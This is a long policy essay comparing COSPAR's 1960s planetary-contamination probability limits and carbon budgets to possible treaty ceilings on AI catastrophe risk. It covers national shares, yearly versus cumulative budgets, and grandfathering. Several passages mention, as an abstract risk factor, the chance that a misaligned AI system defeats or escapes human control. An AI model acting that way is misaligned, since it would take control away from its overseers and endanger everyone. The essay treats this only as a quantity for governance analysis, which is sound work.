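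The total was roughly what the 1964 limits implied. NASA's proposal assumed 70 landers and 30 flybys. *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* (Steg and Cornell, 1969) reports that Sagan and Coleman had assumed any organism aboard a lander would get out and then have a 1 in 100 chance of contaminating the planet. Under the 1964 limits, the 70 landers would then together pose a risk of 7 in 100,000. The 30 flybys would add 90 in 100,000 if every unsterilised craft that hit the planet contaminated it. The sum is 97 in 100,000, just under 1 in 1,000.

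Decision 16 set all four parts of a ceiling. The harm was the contamination of a planet that mattered to the search for life, and the maximum probability was 1 in 1,000. The period was the time needed for biological exploration, which COSPAR assumed would take 100 missions over 20 years, ending in 1988. The weakest part was the fourth, which was to settle whose estimate would count. COSPAR recommended that members send it their sterilisation procedures and calculations within six months of each launch, so every launching nation in effect assessed itself.

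### The national shares

Before 1966, according to Meltzer, COSPAR set the limits for individual missions itself. After that it divided the total among the nations that launched spacecraft and left each to divide its own share. The table gives the shares in units of 1 in 100,000, so the total is 100. The US share of 44, for example, appears as 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ in the original documents.

| Nation | Share (in 100,000) |
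|---|---|
| United States | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 44 |
| All other nations together | 12 |
| Total | 100 |

The shares followed the plain addition rule, with nothing held back for unidentified causes. They applied to each planet separately, so the United States had a share of 44 for Mars and another 44 for Venus. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) attributes the US figure to a COSPAR resolution, but the text of Decision 16 that Stabekis quotes names no nation.

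Meltzer's table gives no reasons for the numbers, but they fit a bargain between two rivals who would accept nothing less than equal shares, with a small amount set aside for latecomers. They also fit the activity at the time, when only the two superpowers were sending spacecraft to other planets. The shares were not proportional to population, since the superpowers had about 12% of the world's people and received 88% of the permitted risk.

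The limits were not legally binding. *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (Tennen, 2002) describes them as scientific self-regulation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made planetary protection part of international law. Its Article IX obliges states to avoid "harmful contamination" and to adopt appropriate measures where necessary (quoted in Sterns, 1999, *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology*). The article does not define "harmful" and contains no number, so Barengoltz and colleagues are mistaken in tracing the 1 in 1,000 figure to the treaty. A state that exceeded its share would therefore have broken a recommendation, but whether it had also broken the treaty would have been debatable.

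### From the US share to single missions

Inside the United States, NASA's Planetary Quarantine Officer divided the national share among missions. The officer considered the type of each mission and how many similar ones were likely to follow. Exotech, a consulting firm, kept accounts of the estimated chance that each past mission had contaminated its target and the projected allowances for missions still being planned.

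Before launch, each project had to show by calculation that its risk was below its allowance. The formula multiplied the number of microbes aboard by the chances that one would survive the journey, reach the planet, get out of the craft alive and grow. The officer could specify the values used in the formula, so a project could not meet its allowance just by choosing convenient assumptions. Projects reported again after launch and at the end of the mission.

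Hall, who worked on planetary quarantine at NASA, lists the allowances for a dozen missions. Those for Mars were as follows.

| Missions | Type | Allowance for each (in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Mariner 3 and 4 | Flyby | 4.5 |
| Mariner 6 and 7 | Flyby | 3 |
| Mariner 8 and 9 | Orbiter | 7.1 |
| Viking (two launches) | Orbiter and lander | 10 |

According to Hall, the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters at the expense of landers. A flyby could often meet its limit with reliable guidance alone, because it posed little danger if it missed the planet. With a much tighter limit, NASA might have had to sterilise the whole craft. A lander needed expensive decontamination in any case, and a tighter limit mostly meant more of it. Complying therefore took less work for flybys and orbiters, even though Viking, a lander mission, received the largest allowance for Mars.

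Extra decontamination could require little additional heating time. Meltzer reports that engineers did not know whether a capsule like Viking's would carry 100,000 microbes or a billion, a ten-thousandfold uncertainty that changed the necessary heating time by a little over 20 hours. Each tenfold cut in surviving microbes therefore took about five more hours of heat, although long heating also strained the components.

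Each of the two Viking missions first received an allowance of 7.2 in 100,000, or 14.4 in 100,000 for the pair. The officer raised the pair's allowance to 20 in 100,000, nearly half of the total US share for Mars, because earlier Mariner missions there had succeeded. The allowance set before a flyby has to cover the chance of a crash. Once trackers have watched the spacecraft pass safely, most of that chance is gone, and the recorded risk can be smaller than the officer had set aside.

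The scheme seems to have depended on such revisions. The eight Mars allowances in Hall's table add up to 49.2 in 100,000, more than the national share of 44, and COSPAR expected many more missions at the time. Some of the risk in that sum never arose, for instance because Mariner 8 fell into the Atlantic soon after launch and used none of its allowance of 7.1. It is harder to decide whether a party should be able to reuse risk in this way when nobody can observe that the danger has passed, as trackers could with a spacecraft.

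### The dispute over Soviet missions

In November 1965, before the national shares existed, the Soviet Union launched Venus 3, which carried a capsule meant to land on Venus. The landing failed, and the spacecraft reportedly hit the planet. Soviet officials said that they had sterilised the capsule, but some in the West doubted this because the officials gave no figures and made the claim only afterwards.

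*Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities* (Schalkowsky, 1966), written for NASA, estimated how much of the permitted risk this flight had used. The calculation separated the Soviet engineers' actions from conditions on Venus. In the worse case, the unsterilised spacecraft had certainly entered the atmosphere, and there was an even chance that it had also passed microbes to the sterilised capsule. Schalkowsky added these probabilities, 1 and 0.5, and multiplied the sum by a 1 in 100 chance that microbes would come loose alive in the atmosphere and a 1 in 10 chance that they would grow there, which gave 150 in 100,000. In the better case, only the capsule had entered, and the estimate was 5 in 100,000.

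At the upper figure, Venus 3 alone had used one and a half times the limit for all nations' missions to Venus. Even at the lower figure, 100 such flights would exceed the limit five times over. Schalkowsky concluded that Soviet procedures were inconsistent with the goals NASA supported. Yet even the upper figure left a 99.85% chance that Venus 3 had not contaminated Venus, so the flight probably had not made future precautions unnecessary.

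Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) went further in *Planetary Contamination II*, arguing that no American restraint could bring the risk of contaminating Mars or Venus below the level that Soviet missions had already set or would set later. The United States could only avoid adding much to that risk. Much stricter American precautions would therefore raise the cost of exploration without significantly reducing the risk. They compared the problem to radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, where one nation's policy also has to take account of what others do.

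They proposed estimating how many living microbes Soviet craft had delivered and would deliver over the next decade or so, then holding the American contribution to a fixed fraction of that number. They wanted the Soviet Union to release details about Venus 3 and Zond 2, a probe that may have hit Mars. If it refused, they saw no logical alternative to relaxing the American rules, for example by allowing sterilisation with gas instead of heat.

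A rule of this kind removes the limit on total contamination. If the American contribution may equal half of the Soviet one, the total can reach one and a half times whatever the Soviet Union produces. The rule would also give American engineers a reason to estimate Soviet contamination high, since a higher estimate would increase their own allowance.

Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg answered that a quarantine differs from an immigration policy because it aims to prevent even one organism from taking hold. An allowance proportional to earlier arrivals therefore makes no sense. They compared Mars to a dry forest. If the person ahead throws in a lighted match, which may go out, the people behind are not entitled to throw more. They also found the case for relaxation inconsistent. A companion paper had argued that spacecraft were very unlikely to contaminate Mars at all, and if so, Zond 2 had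 not used up any of the limit.

They conceded that Soviet missions slightly lowered the value of American care, because the planet might already be contaminated. This justified only a small relaxation of American precautions, in proportion to the chance that it was. Suppose that Soviet craft contaminate a planet with probability q, and that American craft would independently do so with probability p. The American missions then add p(1 − q) to the total probability of contamination, so precautions become pointless only as q approaches 1. At Schalkowsky's upper estimate for Venus, q is 0.0015, so American precautions keep 99.85% of their value even though the limit has already been exceeded.

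The formula assumes independence, but Murray and colleagues' argument is stronger without that assumption. Schalkowsky's estimate was low almost entirely because Venus seemed hostile to life. Suppose, as in Harrison and North's extreme example, that either any microbe from Earth could spread on Venus or none could. If Venus 3 delivered live microbes, then either they have already contaminated the planet or no microbe from Earth can, and an unsterilized American craft would make no difference.

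The planets were probably not that uniform. Sagan and colleagues pointed out that a craft that crashes by accident encounters average conditions on Mars, while a lander heads for the warm, wet places where microbes are most likely to grow. If a crash didn't contaminate Mars, that would therefore be little evidence that a lander wouldn't. This makes their view the more convincing one for missions designed to look for life.

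The two sides also disagreed about how the Soviet Union would react. Sagan and colleagues thought that credible American precautions could make Soviet scientists take the problem more seriously, and that relaxing them would have the opposite effect. They suggested giving the Soviet Union American sterilisation technology, including heat-resistant batteries. Neither side offered evidence about Soviet behaviour, and Sagan's opponents wanted Soviet data because so little was available.

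Steg and Cornell took Soviet secrecy as given and analysed only the American programme. They asked whether a stricter limit was worth a delay, given that the search for life would be over once astronauts landed with their own microbes. In one version of their model, the loss from contaminating Mars and the loss of all the data from 30 missions each counted as 100. Flying at once with a 1 in 100 chance of a living organism aboard gave an expected loss of 19.4, and postponing the programme by one mission to reach 1 in 1,000 raised it to 21.7. Flying without any sterilisation gave an expected loss of 56.4, and postponing by one mission to reach 1 in 10 cut it to 25.7. A delay was therefore well worth accepting for basic sterilisation but not for tightening the limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although the answer shifted when they valued an uncontaminated Mars more highly.

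### Why COSPAR gave up the limit

Every calculation under the scheme needed the probability that a microbe from Earth would grow on the target planet. The National Research Council said that this number had little scientific basis and that estimates varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. Sagan and Coleman had used 1 in 100 for Mars. In 1970, the US Space Science Board recommended 1 in 10,000. In 1978, after the Viking landers found a cold, dry surface without organic matter, a committee of the Board chose a value below 1 in 10 billion for most of the surface, with higher values underground and at the poles.

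Because the formula multiplies its terms, dividing the growth estimate by ten lets a craft carry ten times as many microbes and still meet the same allowance. The revision between 1970 and 1978 would have let it carry a million times as many. That change was so large that it hardly mattered whether a nation's share was 44 or 12. For the outer planets, the estimate fell below 1 in 100 trillion. Barengoltz and colleagues calculated that at this level even a craft a hundred times dirtier than usual would meet any allowance then in force, so the limit no longer restricted anyone's missions there.

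The scientists who supplied the growth estimates had always been reluctant to do so. The committee behind the 1978 values wrote that assigning numerical probabilities "to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate", and it provided them only because NASA's rules required a number. Barengoltz and colleagues also describe administrative problems. An allowance depended on how many missions would follow, and forecasts of that number kept changing. Officials had also revised the policy case by case, so each new project negotiated its own requirements and often sought a waiver.

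In 1982 NASA proposed a policy without an overall probability, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. It sorts missions into five categories by type and destination, and sets precautions for each. A mission to a body of no biological interest needs none. A Mars orbiter needs clean assembly and a carefully chosen trajectory, while a Mars lander also needs a count of the microbes aboard and possibly partial sterilisation. Missions that return to Earth have their own category. COSPAR kept the reporting requirements, and a few probabilities remained in the detailed rules, such as the chance that an orbiter stays in orbit for a given number of years.

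Once the total limit was dropped, nations no longer needed shares of it, because any nation could fly any mission that took the prescribed precautions. This was simpler, and it spared scientists from inventing numbers, but it also removed the only rule that became stricter as the number of missions grew. Doubling the number of Mars landers would have roughly halved the risk allowed for each under the old limit, but under the categories the precautions stay the same and the combined risk roughly doubles.

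No one knows whether the parties kept within the limit. North and colleagues estimated that each Viking lander was far below its allowance, but there was no comparable public account of the Soviet missions, and nobody has searched Mars for microbes from Earth thoroughly enough to tell.

### What carries over to AI

COSPAR's division of labour would suit an AI agreement well. The international body set one total and divided it among nations, and each nation chose how to divide its own share, so COSPAR never had to negotiate over individual spacecraft. The superpowers received equal shares, which required no estimate of how much risk either one was producing. An equal split would help the United States and China, which would find such estimates hard to agree on, but it would not determine the shares of other countries.

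The first difficulty in dividing AI risk this way is the share for everyone else. A single pool of 12 for the rest of the world mattered little in 1969, because nobody else was flying to the planets. Developers in many countries are already building or adapting AI systems, and they would want to know who could draw on the pool and in what order. A second difficulty is that a government dividing its share of AI risk would be deciding what rival companies may build, whereas NASA's officer divided risk among the agency's own spacecraft.

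Little was at stake in the division itself, either. By Meltzer's figures, halving a lander's allowance would have required about an hour and a half of extra heating. No known treatment halves the risk from an advanced AI system so easily. If a smaller share of an AI risk limit prevented a country from training its next model, the loss would affect its income and perhaps its military position, and governments would not leave the division to a committee of scientists.

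That committee was also unusual because its members were largely the people whose research the limit protected. Contaminating Mars would have hurt Soviet biologists as much as American ones, and few people in the 1960s stood to profit from launching a contaminated spacecraft. An AI catastrophe would also harm every country, and far more severely, which gives governments a stronger reason to act. But the developers who would have to hold back stand to gain a great deal from going ahead, and some of them doubt that the danger is real.

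Estimates of compliance with a limit on AI risk would be at least as open to dispute as those for Venus 3. Schalkowsky's upper figure for that flight was 30 times the lower one. The flight could have used anywhere from about a ninth of the share of 44 that the Soviet Union later received to more than three times that share. The gap came from uncertainty about where two pieces of hardware had gone, which is much easier to establish than whether an AI system would escape human control.

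The argument that Murray and colleagues made will probably be made about AI too, because any state that believes its rival has already broken an AI ceiling can call its own restraint pointless. The same reply applies. Suppose the ceiling is 0.1% and the rival's systems pose a risk of 10%. If the risks are independent, a state that avoids adding its own risk still reduces the total risk by 90% as much as it would if the rival posed none. The reply is weaker if both countries' systems share a hidden flaw, since the rival's systems might then cause the catastrophe anyway. But contamination on Mars could already have happened without anyone knowing, while a global AI catastrophe would be obvious, so until one occurs no state can claim that the damage is already done.

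The chance of growth has a close counterpart in AI, the chance that a misaligned system could defeat human control. This chance is a factor in the risk from every developer, as the chance of growth was in the risk from every spacecraft. If assessors revised their estimate of it a hundredfold, parties far over their shares could end up well within them, or the reverse, without changing anything they do. COSPAR responded to this problem by prescribing precautions for each type of mission. AI companies have mostly started with that approach, using safeguards that depend on what a given model can do. Like COSPAR's categories, these safeguards do not become stricter as the number of models grows.

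## Yearly limits and cumulative budgets

COSPAR could cap the risk to Mars with a single total because it expected biological exploration to end by 1988. AI development has no known end date, so governments would have to decide what period their limit covers. A yearly limit caps the probability of catastrophe in each year, regardless of the risk taken in earlier years. A cumulative budget caps the probability over a whole period, such as a decade, so risk taken in one year leaves less for the rest of the period.

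### From one year to many

Let hₜ be the chance of catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period then has the same form as for separate sources of risk:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − hₜ)

Here, however, the years need not be independent, because each hₜ already takes the earlier years' safety into account.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 every year, the cumulative probability P is about 0.1% after ten years and 1% after a century. It passes 50% after roughly 6,900 years and approaches certainty if the yearly risk never falls. P approaches certainty under any constant yearly risk above zero, so a stricter yearly limit only postpones the result. Over a fixed period, a cumulative limit is easy to convert into a yearly one. For example, the three blocs' ceiling of 1 in 1,000 over ten years is equivalent to about 1 in 10,000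 a year.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows that even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years requires an extinction risk below 2 in a million per century. Thorstad argues that people should concentrate on the risk in nearby periods, since they have little control over distant ones. This is a good reason not to write a treaty budget for the next thousand years, but a much weaker reason not to write one for the next decade or two, when today's governments and companies will still be making many of the decisions.

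A constant yearly limit can also allow more total risk than a constant danger that may not exist. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that AI carries a yearly risk of 1%, and otherwise it carries none. The first year's risk is 1 in 10,000. Each safe year makes the dangerous possibility less likely, and the total risk over all years can never exceed 1 in 100. But if the yearly limit were 1 in 10,000, the parties could take new risks as the estimate fell, bringing each year's risk back up to the limit. The total would then climb towards certainty.

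### What budgets did to timing in climate policy

Climate negotiators first tried to control the rate of emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped each industrial country's average emissions from 2008 to 2012. *The history and politics of the carbon budget* (Lahn, 2018) recounts that three researchers had proposed cumulative budgets as early as 1989. They called such a budget an approximation because they thought the timing of emissions affected the warming.

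Later research largely removed that worry. As carbon dioxide builds up in the air, each extra tonne there traps a little less heat, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of new emissions, so each tonne emitted causes about the same warming. In 2009, two papers in *Nature* used this finding to calculate total carbon dioxide emissions consistent with a warming limit of 2 °C. A total would work poorly for methane, because its effect on temperature fades much sooner than carbon dioxide's.

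A total also lets whoever holds it choose when to use it. A government can emit heavily now and plan steep cuts for later, or exceed the budget and promise to remove the excess from the air. McLaren (2020), in *Guest post*, argues that computer models encouraged this. The models minimised the cost of meeting a target and gave less weight to future costs, so they favoured removal in later decades over expensive near-term cuts. McLaren and a co-author call the results "technologies of prevarication". Budgets made postponement easier to justify, though by McLaren's own account, hopes for nuclear power and carbon capture had already delayed action under earlier targets.

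The emissions cuts that governments left until later are now due. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that the world will inevitably exceed 1.5 °C for a time. In UNEP's lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C before falling, which would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035 and removing more carbon. Governments' pledges, even if fully kept, would cut emissions by 11–15%. The Global Carbon Project calculates that new removal methods, which exclude tree planting, currently offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions a year.

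An AI developer could similarly use a ten-year allowance in two years and promise that safety research will make the other eight harmless. But research can only reduce a later year's risk to zero. No term in the formula can be negative, so a developer cannot later offset a risk it has already run, whereas removing carbon dioxide can offset earlier emissions.

Revised estimates also disrupt cumulative budgets more than yearly limits. Lahn describes a heated dispute over a 2017 paper that put the carbon budget for 1.5 °C close to what scientists had previously allowed for 2 °C. A revision that shrank the remaining budget would be harder to absorb. Suppose the parties to an AI treaty have used half of a ten-year budget after five years, and assessors then discover that every activity was twice as dangerous as they had thought. The parties would have used the whole budget and would have to stop.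 Under a yearly limit, they would only have to halve their risky activity from then on, but the total risk for the decade would be 50% higher than planned.

### Whether a survived risk refills the budget

In 2016, users of the forum LessWrong debated whether a risk budget refills after a risk is survived, under *Risk Contracts*, a post that proposed tradeable allowances for the risk of destroying the world. A critic gave the example of a trip to the cinema with a 1 in 10 million risk of death. The trip carries an expected loss beforehand, but a cinema-goer who comes home unharmed has lost nothing and has a whole future to risk again, so the critic concluded that the budget refills. The post's author disagreed, arguing that each act uses up some of the expected future, in proportion to the fraction of possible futures it destroys, and that surviving does not restore that fraction.

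The critic tested the idea on a game of Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver and a spin of the cylinder before each pull. The post's rule subtracts the probability of disaster from the budget after each act, so a player who starts with a budget of 1 must stop after six pulls, as if death were then certain. But a player who pulls the trigger seven times still has a (5/6)⁷, or 28%, chance of surviving. The rule subtracts 7/6, more than the whole budget, if the seven pulls count as separate acts, but only 0.72 if they count as one.

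The author correctly replied that this hardly matters when the probabilities are small. When they are large, the player can add hazards instead of probabilities. Seven pulls then give a 72% chance of death, however the player groups them.

The parties must also decide whether the budget refills after a safe period, since better arithmetic does not settle this. Suppose a Russian roulette player accepts a 1 in 6 risk of death and resets that limit after surviving each pull. Every pull complies with the limit, but the chance of surviving 25 pulls is about 1%. Similarly, if a ten-year AI budget of 1 in 1,000 refilled after each safe year, the parties could run a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year, or about 1% over the decade. That yearly limit would be ten times looser than the roughly 1 in 10,000 a year that the original budget allows on average.

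The critic is right that having survived earlier pulls is no reason to refuse the next one. A player who has survived five pulls faces the same 1 in 6 chance of death as a beginner, so anyone who thought the first pull worth the risk should think the same of the sixth, if nothing else has changed. But the author is right that someone who intends to reset the count after each success has not really promised to keep the total risk below a limit.

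Under a treaty ceiling, governments promise the people who would share the harm that their plan will stay within a limit, so the budget should not refill within the agreed period. NASA departed from this principle in a small way when it enlarged Viking's allowance after earlier Mariner probes had succeeded. Governments can agree on a new budget once the period is over, but they could no longer claim that the old number limits the risk over both periods.

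Surviving can still provide evidence that later risks are lower, as each harmless pull of the trigger would if the revolver might be empty. But the evidence would be weak. If assessors thought yearly risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 were equally likely, ten safe years would lower the probability of the 1-in-100 risk only from 50% to about 48%.

The critic also thought budgets unnecessary, because people can take a risk whenever its benefits outweigh the potential harm. The author answered that this rule fails when many people decide separately. If a thousand developers each accepted an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe for a large private gain, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%.

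### Risks that outlast the decision

Gan's state hazard, the danger of having a model in use, normally ends when the developer shuts the model down. But if the developer has released the weights for download, the danger persists because nobody can recall the copies other people hold.

Suppose releasing a model adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 in each of the next 20 years, or about 20 in 100,000 altogether. When the developer decides whether to publish the model, a yearly limit would count only the first year's risk. If developers released one such model every year and the risks added up, ten years of releases would fill a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, leaving no room for any other risky activity. A ten-year budget would also undercount the risk from releases near its end. A release in the tenth year would count for only 1 in 100,000, leaving the other 19 in 100,000 to whoever negotiates the next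 budget.

Counting the full 20 at the time of release closes both gaps. It treats the release the way a carbon budget treats a tonne of carbon dioxide, and it makes the developer account for the whole amount while it can still choose not to publish. But assessors would have to forecast 20 years of danger. Better defences might make the model harmless within five years, or users might find ways to make it far more capable.

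Counting the risk against each year's limit would avoid most of that forecasting. It would also encourage those who can still reduce the danger, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, to do so. But the original developer can do little about copies already in circulation, and it may have gone out of business. Other parties' allowances would then shrink because of a decision they did not make.

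The parties could combine the two methods by counting the total forecast risk against the budget at release and revising it each year. If 15 in 100,000 were still counted and new defences cut the forecast to 5, the other 10 would return to the budget. This differs from refilling because the returned risk was set aside for future years, which the parties now expect to be less dangerous. If the forecast rose, the extra risk could come out of the common reserve. Counting the total at release would still discourage careless publication, whichever state is held responsible for it.

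### Fairness between generations

Germany's highest court has considered how fast one generation may use up a shared budget. A 2019 law required the country to cut emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 but did not set out later cuts. The emissions it permitted until 2030 would use up most of the national carbon budget that an expert council had calculated. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), one generation must not use large parts of the budget while leaving the next with drastic cuts and severe losses of freedom.

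The court considered the budget figure too uncertain to use as an exact legal test. It did not order deeper cuts before 2030, but it required legislators to specify how emissions would fall after that date. An AI treaty could adopt the same remedy. If it lets today's developers use most of a budget early, it should state in advance what later developers will have to give up.

Early AI risk is less one-sided than early emissions, because the people who take the risk are also exposed to it. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, models a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. With Jones's central assumptions, spending 15.8% of economic output throughout that period to reduce the risk is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. Future people still depend entirely on a decision they have no say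 in.

In passages from *The Precipice* reproduced in *What is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "strict risk budget over our entire future". The budget covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential from any cause. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the one before (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 90.5%, because the risks would sum to only 10% even over infinitely many centuries.

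Ord thinks a steady decline may not need ever greater effort, since better institutions and understanding would reduce the risk in many later centuries at once. The post describes the alternative of reaching an extremely low level of risk and staying there. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%. Both routes matter most for irreversible harms. If a treaty's threshold were a million deaths, humanity would probably recover from a catastrophe at that threshold, and later generations would still have a future to protect.

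A ceiling that falls over time creates an obligation to reduce risk but doesn't predict that risk will fall. Some economists expect a decline because richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. *Summary*, an outline of another paper by Thorstad, gives an objection to one such model, which links risk to consumption. The most worrying risks probably come from technological growth instead, so greater wealth gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

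The case for using more of the budget early is strongest when a dangerous transition would lead to a safer state. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), argue that stopping progress is not safe once risky technology exists, and that faster progress can lower cumulative risk by bringing forward technical solutions and the wealth to pay for safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also uses cumulative probability to assess whether superintelligent AI should arrive sooner or later.

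Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain in their paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) that doing the same risky experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace. If the hazard rises with the square of the pace, ten experiments in one year are ten times as dangerous in total as one experiment a year for ten years. Competing AI developers have less time to test each system and to learn from the last one, so the hazard probably rises faster than the pace. That weakens the case for a short, intense transition unless the danger of waiting is large.

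### Three timetables for the same total

The table shows three ways to divide the three blocs' ceiling of 1 in 1,000 over ten years. The level timetable allows the same risk every year, while the declining one allows a fifth less each year. The early block puts all the risk in the first two years. The last column shows the result if each pattern continues for a century.

| Timetable | Year 1 | Year 10 | Used after 5 years | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years |
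|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | about 100 |
| Declining | 2.2 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Early block | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

*All figures are in 10,000.*

The level timetable is the simplest to administer and leaves the most for developers who start late, but it works poorly when a single activity carries a large risk. A training run with a 3 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe would exceed the limit in any year, although the decade's budget could cover three such runs. Letting parties save unused allowances would solve this, much as Kyoto's five-year averages let a country offset a year of high emissions with a year of low ones. Saving would also remove the incentive to use an allowance before it expires.

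The early block suits a transition that is short and final, but it relies on the risk falling to zero afterwards. If systems built in the first two years continued to pose a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 a year, the remaining eight years would add 4 in 10,000 and exceed the ceiling. The parties would also face their hardest obligation after they had enjoyed the benefits. They could then argue that the budget should be restored because no catastrophe had occurred.

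The declining timetable is the easiest to defend if nobody knows when the transition will end. It allows present developers more risk than their successors, but it always leaves some of the budget for later years, and continuing it for a century adds little to the total risk. However, it depends on future governments accepting limits that an earlier government set, and it forgoes part of the benefit of waiting for safety research.

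All three timetables assume that the parties can start near the permitted level. At the Delphi panel's highest estimate for a single domain, the world would use up the ten-year budget in about a week, and a gradual reduction from the present level would exceed the ceiling almost immediately.

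## Shares based on existing risk

A timetable limits how much risk the world may take each year, but it leaves open who may take it. Grandfathering settles this by giving each party the same fraction of the permitted risk as it already produces. If party i now produces a risk of rᵢ, all parties together produce R, and the ceiling is C, then party i's share is

sᵢ = C × rᵢ / R

In the three-bloc example, the ceiling of 10 in 10,000 divides into shares of 6 for Bloc A, 3 for Bloc B and 1 for the rest of the world. The rule looks even-handed because every bloc must cut its risk, or may increase it, by the same percentage.

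The formula also has the technical advantage that errors affecting all parties equally cancel out. Suppose assessors decide they overestimated tenfold the chance that a misaligned system could defeat human control. If that chance affects every bloc's risk in the same way, all the estimates fall by the same proportion and the shares stay at 6, 3 and 1. Errors that affect the blocs differently do not cancel out. For example, if Bloc B publishes its model weights, an assessor who worries mainly about terrorists might put the ratio at 3:6:1, and Blocs A and B would swap shares.

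### Pure and moderate forms

The split of 6, 3 and 1 is based only on past use. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, calls this approach strong grandfathering and rejects it for carbon because it would deny poor countries the emissions they need to develop. Weak grandfathering uses past emissions only to break ties. Moderate grandfathering, which Knight defends, always treats past emissions as one reason for a larger share, but other reasons, such as poverty, can outweigh it.

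The rule can be permanent or temporary, and most supporters want it only as a transition. Some climate proposals, for example, start from existing emissions and move to equal shares per person by an agreed date. The European Union's carbon market began in a similar way. In 2005–2007, member states had to give at least 95% of allowances to carbon-emitting businesses for free, and in 2008–2012 at least 90%.

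### Kyoto's base year

The Kyoto Protocol expressed each industrial country's limit as a percentage of its own emissions in 1990. Most of these countries had to cut their emissions to 92% of that level, while Australia's could rise to 108% and Iceland's to 110%. Developing countries had no limits. A country that emitted 500 million tonnes in 1990 and had a limit of 92% could therefore emit an average of 460 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012.

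Russia and Ukraine had limits of 100% of their 1990 emissions. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and much of its heavy industry then collapsed. By 2008, Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level and Ukraine's were less than half of it. Both countries therefore had more allowances than they could expect to use, a surplus that critics called "hot air". They could sell it to other countries, which could then exceed their own limits even though the sellers had made no effort to cut emissions. The negotiators knew about the collapse in 1997, so they granted the surplus largely as a concession.

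A base year for AI could have the same effect. Suppose Bloc B has a share of 3 in 10,000, and a financial crash then closes its most dangerous laboratories, reducing its risk to 1 in 10,000. If Bloc B sells the unused 2 in 10,000 to Bloc A, the world stays within the ceiling, but a risk that had disappeared by chance comes back.

### The cost of abrupt change

The most common moral argument for grandfathering is based on settled expectations. People invested and planned their lives under rules that allowed emissions, and they would lose more from a sudden change than people who never relied on emitting. If a fair division takes such losses into account, past emitters should get somewhat more, at least for a time.

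Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, imagines two equally rich parties that emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. Equal shares would make the first party cut 5 tonnes and the second none. Knight thinks a split of 6 and 4 would cause less hardship. Australia and Germany were close to this case because they were about equally rich, but Australians emitted twice as much per person. A limit of 6 tonnes per person would have required a 67% cut in Australia and a 33% cut in Germany.

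The argument works by handing out allowances from zero. Suppose parties that used to emit 6 and 3 tonnes must share 5, and each already has 2. Without the last tonne, the high emitter would have to cut its emissions by two-thirds and the low emitter by only one-third, so the tonne should go to the high emitter. The resulting split of 3 and 2 is less favourable to the high emitter than the 3.3 and 1.7 that strict proportion would give. The argument does not depend on each tonne being harder for a high emitter to cut. Knight thinks the opposite is usually true, because high emitters have more cheap savings left.

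For AI, the argument for giving larger shares to parties that already create more risk works only where a party cannot reduce that risk without losing something it depends on. A country with coal power stations cannot quickly cut emissions without losing electricity. A developer depends on its AI systems, but it may be able to make them much safer through better testing and security while keeping most of their value. The claim to a larger share is therefore weakest for risk that a developer could easily avoid.

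In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Rudolf Schuessler (2017) bases a different defence on luck. He argues that people in industrial countries discovered in 1990, through no fault of their own, that they would have to change their way of life. In his view, victims of such a shock deserve time to adapt, though not compensation, if they are fairly well off. This would justify a series of proportional cuts from a reference year such as 1990.

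The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that people have no claim to compensation if they should have seen that the old arrangement was illegitimate. For example, men cannot ask women to compensate them for losing unfair advantages at work. Knight replies that most individuals are not responsible for their country's policies, and that the harm from driving a car is too remote and diffuse to be obvious to the driver.

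That reply would support protecting a hospital or small business that came to rely on an AI system without knowing its dangers. It gives much weaker support for protecting the developers that promised in Seoul in 2024 to set risk thresholds, since they could hardly call a later limit unforeseeable. If people deserve time to adapt, those companies' time arguably began with that promise.

Governments can also protect people from losses without giving anyone a larger share of the risk. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* lists transitional aid and compensation, alongside exemptions, as ways to soften a change of rules. For example, a government could pay a hospital to replace a dangerous AI system. Exempting the system instead would leave everyone else exposed to its risk.

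Exemptions can also delay the transition they are meant to ease. The US Clean Air Act exempted existing power plants from many of its requirements, and *Grandfathering Coal* (2016) describes how this discouraged utilities from updating old plants or building new ones. An AI treaty that exempted existing models could similarly encourage developers to keep older, less safe models in service.

### Claims from first use

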